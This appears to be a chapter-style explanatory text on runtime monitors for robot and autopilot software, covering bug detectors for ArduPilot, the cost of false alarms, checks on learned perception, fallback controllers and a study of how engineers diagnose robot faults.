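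During a flight, the method did little better than guessing, with an accuracy between 50% and 58% for most of the flight, where guessing would give 50%. It relied most on totals, such as the number of instructions executed, so it may have been recognising flights that ended unusually early or late. The researchers point out that they took each reading after a fixed number of instructions, which removed the variation in that signal. As tested, the method could help a developer sort simulations run overnight, but it could not give useful warnings during a flight.

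The recording tool made a simple Linux command take 186 times as long, but it added no measurable time to an ArduPilot flight, because robot programs spend much of their time waiting for the next reading.

The researchers also tested how much delay a robot tolerates, using a simulated Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. They routed messages through an extra node that held each one for between 4 milliseconds and 1 second. Without it, the robot's closest approach to its waypoints averaged 0.87 m over ten missions. With it, the average was 2.10 m, and the robot did worse at 59 of the 60 waypoints. On one mission, 60% of normal runs reached the final point, compared with 5% or fewer of the delayed runs. (The paper labels these percentages as failures, but wherever one is zero, another of its tables has no finishing time for successful runs, so they must be successes.)

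The length of the delay hardly mattered. Delaying the wheel measurements on that mission by 4 milliseconds gave an average miss of 6.79 m, and delaying them by a full second gave 6.80 m. A timing effect should grow with the delay, so the extra node itself probably caused the error, perhaps by changing how the programs connected. This is evidence that monitoring can harm a robot's performance, at least when the monitor reroutes messages, as ROSMonitoring does when it filters them. Anyone who installs such a monitor should compare the robot's driving with and without it before relying on the alarms.

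In *Detecting Semantic Bugs in Autopilot Software by Classifying Anomalous Variables*, Huang, Guyer and Rife examined variables inside the ArduPilot program. They chose the part that uses pitch and throttle to control height and airspeed, which contains 283 of the autopilot's roughly 15,000 variables. They planted nine bugs there, each forcing the program to always take the same branch of a decision, and added one real bug that sometimes stopped an aircraft from changing from vertical to level flight. The planted bugs made the simulated aircraft descend early, climb without limit or fly past its last waypoint.

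A classifier trained on 56 of the 283 internal variables (20%) recognised at least 60% of the moments at which each bug was active, and more than 90% for many of the bugs. Monitoring only the autopilot's radio inputs and outputs worked much worse. For one bug that made the aircraft overshoot, it detected at most 8% of those moments, and using all 283 internal variables raised the detection rate by 92 percentage points. The aircraft flew normally until near the end of that flight, so there was little to notice from outside.

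These rates are for known bugs. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each bug on examples of it in action. They justify this as a test of whether the idea can work at all. The experiment does not show how well a single detector would find a previously unseen bug.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The autopilot detector had a specificity of 99%, meaning it stayed quiet in 99% of cases without an active bug. It may be less reliable than this figure suggests, depending on what counted as a case.

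A monitor that checks one rule ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1% of them raise a false alarm, the robot gets 360 false alarms an hour. If one in 100,000 does, it gets 0.36 an hour, or about one every three hours. Fifty rules with that lower rate would produce 18 an hour. If the robot has a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours, even one such rule will produce 360 false alarms for every dangerous fault.

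Huang, Guyer and Rife counted each snapshot of the variables as a case, and took 100 snapshots a second. Their 1% false-alarm rate therefore means about one false alarm a second. Other studies count cases differently, so the percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Study | One case | Reported result | Meaning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Guyer and Rife, ArduPilot variables | a snapshot every 0.01 s | 1% of bug-free snapshots flagged | about 3,600 flagged snapshots an hour |
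| Katz and colleagues, ArduPilot flights | a completed flight | 1% of alarms false, with equal numbers of good and faulty flights | about 0.9% of good flights flagged |
| Katz and colleagues, Fetch | a test run with corrupted messages | 25% of alarms false | depends on how many runs are unsafe |

The second row has equal numbers of good and faulty flights because the faulty flights were duplicated. In the original mix of 1,658 good and 120 faulty flights, the same detector would flag about 108 faulty and 15 good ones, so 88% of its alarms would be correct. If one flight in 1,000 were faulty, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

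Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but slows the response. If false alarms at a 1% rate were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million checks, so the autopilot detector would raise a false alarm about every three hours instead of every second. If it flags 60% of the snapshots while a bug is active, it needs about nine on average to collect three in a row, which takes only 0.09 seconds. The real reduction in false alarms would be much smaller, because snapshots a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a false alarm in one probably means a false alarm in the next.

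### Monitors for learned components

A monitor has to detect a learned model's errors through their side effects, because the errors themselves break no rule that a developer could have written into the code.

Corrupted networks are easy to detect. The attack that ruined a robot arm's control network by flipping three bits changes the stored weights, and a periodic checksum over those weights would almost certainly reveal it. A checksum cannot detect when a network with intact weights has learned the wrong thing.

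A runtime monitor can check whether a perception system's outputs are consistent over time. For example, it could raise an alarm when an object near a car's path changes label three times within three seconds. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the pedestrian's label changed 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before the impact, and again no later than 2.7 seconds before it. The monitor would have raised the alarm at least 0.6 seconds before the last moment at which the car could still stop under Uber's braking limits.

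That calculation uses a rule written with hindsight. It is unknown how often the same rule would fire for a harmless plastic bag or a distant cyclist, and Uber had delayed its emergency braking because it feared false alarms. Consistent output is also weak evidence by itself that perception is correct, because a network that misses a person in every frame produces no changing labels for a monitor to flag.

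A monitor that uses another sensor can catch some of those misses. If the camera network detects a clear road but the lidar returns a cluster of points in the car's path, the monitor can detect the conflict without identifying the object. This check is most important for end-to-end models, which may not produce a list of objects, because the monitor can still test the planned path against the lidar points. It can also limit how sharply the steering may change, which would catch the abrupt movements that small image changes caused in the 2026 perturbation tests.

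### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if something acts on it. In the Simplex design, a complicated controller normally runs the robot, a monitor watches it, and a much simpler controller takes over if the monitor raises an alarm. The simpler controller does less but is small enough to test exhaustively or even prove correct.

Huang, Guyer and Rife propose this arrangement for drones. Their fallback autopilot can do little more than land. A handler for crashes and memory failures triggers it, and so does the bug detector. They estimate the chance of an accident from a hidden bug as

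*P*<sub>system</sub> = *P*<sub>testing</sub> × (*P*<sub>handler</sub> + *P*<sub>detector</sub>)

where the terms on the right are the chances that testing misses the bug, that the handler fails to deal with a crash, and that the detector misses a misleading value. With invented figures of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.4, the result is 0.00041. A detector that misses four bugs in ten therefore cuts the risk to about two fifths, which is worth having but no substitute for testing. The formula leaves out the chance that the fallback fails, and also the harm from landing a healthy drone after a false alarm.

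The monitor must hand over while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. In the trace above, the monitor raised its alarm at 1.5 s, when the robot was 0.24 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.8 m/s. Braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.32 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 0.4 m/s even though the rule worked as written. The limit should have been at least 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56 m, or about 0.64 m if the scanner updates only ten times a second. A heavier load that halves the braking deceleration adds another 0.32 m.

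Monitors can also share errors with the software they watch. One ROSRV monitor kept the LandShark vehicle inside a permitted zone by reading its reported location. If that location is 5 m off, the vehicle can leave the zone without triggering the monitor. A magnetic strip buried at the boundary would avoid this problem because its position does not depend on the localisation software.

Discarding a bad command may not stop the robot. Some motor drivers keep executing the last command they accepted, so a monitor that blocks a dangerous turn may leave the robot driving straight on. Replacing the bad command with a safe one avoids this, as long as someone has worked out what is safe at that moment.

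When a monitor detects a fault, the fallback is often to stop. A warehouse cart can usually stop safely anywhere, but a drone cannot, and a car that halts in a fast lane may cause another collision. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi that should have stayed still dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre that was meant to be safer. An ArduPilot safety check responded to a false alarm by switching off a drone's motors when its GPS failed. A fallback therefore needs several options and enough independent information to choose between them, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

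### Finding the cause after an alarm

A monitor usually reports a symptom, and an engineer still has to find the bug. *An Empirical Study on Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined which records help with this. The study began with the causes of 398 bugs that appeared at run time, 135 from ROBUST and 263 from a company that makes delivery and hotel robots.

| Root cause | All 398 | From ROBUST | From the company |
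|---|---|---|---|
| Software implementation | 49% | 66% | 41% |
| System configuration | 24% | 20% | 26% |
| Use or failure of hardware | 15% | 10% | 17% |
| Interaction with the surroundings | 12% | 4% | 16% |

The company's bugs all arose at customers' sites, and a third of them involved hardware or the robot's surroundings, compared with a seventh in ROBUST. In one case, paging devices carried by hotel staff interfered with a robot and made it move uncontrollably. Open-source records probably understate how common such causes are, and checks on physical motion matter most for them.

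The team then recreated 23 of the bugs on a small food-delivery system and asked five graduate students to diagnose each one, for 115 attempts in all. The students started with the programs' text logs. If those were not enough, they could add traces, which record the nodes that handled a task and their order, and finally trajectories, which record how the robot moved and what it sensed.

Logs alone were enough in 28 attempts (24%). Adding traces solved another 49, bringing the total to 67%, and adding trajectories solved seven more, bringing it to 73%. The paper's summary gives improvements of 58% and 8%, but these are shares of the 84 successful attempts. The students had three hours per bug and chose when to ask for more data. Nobody worked with logs alone for the full three hours, so some of the 49 might have been solved without traces given more time.

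Two bugs show why the extra records helped. In one, the robot moved jerkily although every node's log looked normal. The trace showed that commands were bypassing the node that smooths the speed. In the other, the robot stopped at a half-open door although the gap was wide enough for it to pass. Three of the five students found the cause, an excessive safety margin around obstacles, once they could see the trajectory.

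None of them found the bug that made a robot wobble as it drove. The file describing the robot gave the wrong centre of mass, an error that can occur when developers move software to a model with its battery in a different place. The logs, traces and trajectories contained no obvious anomaly. Two students suspected the right file, but neither knew enough about balance to identify the wrong number.
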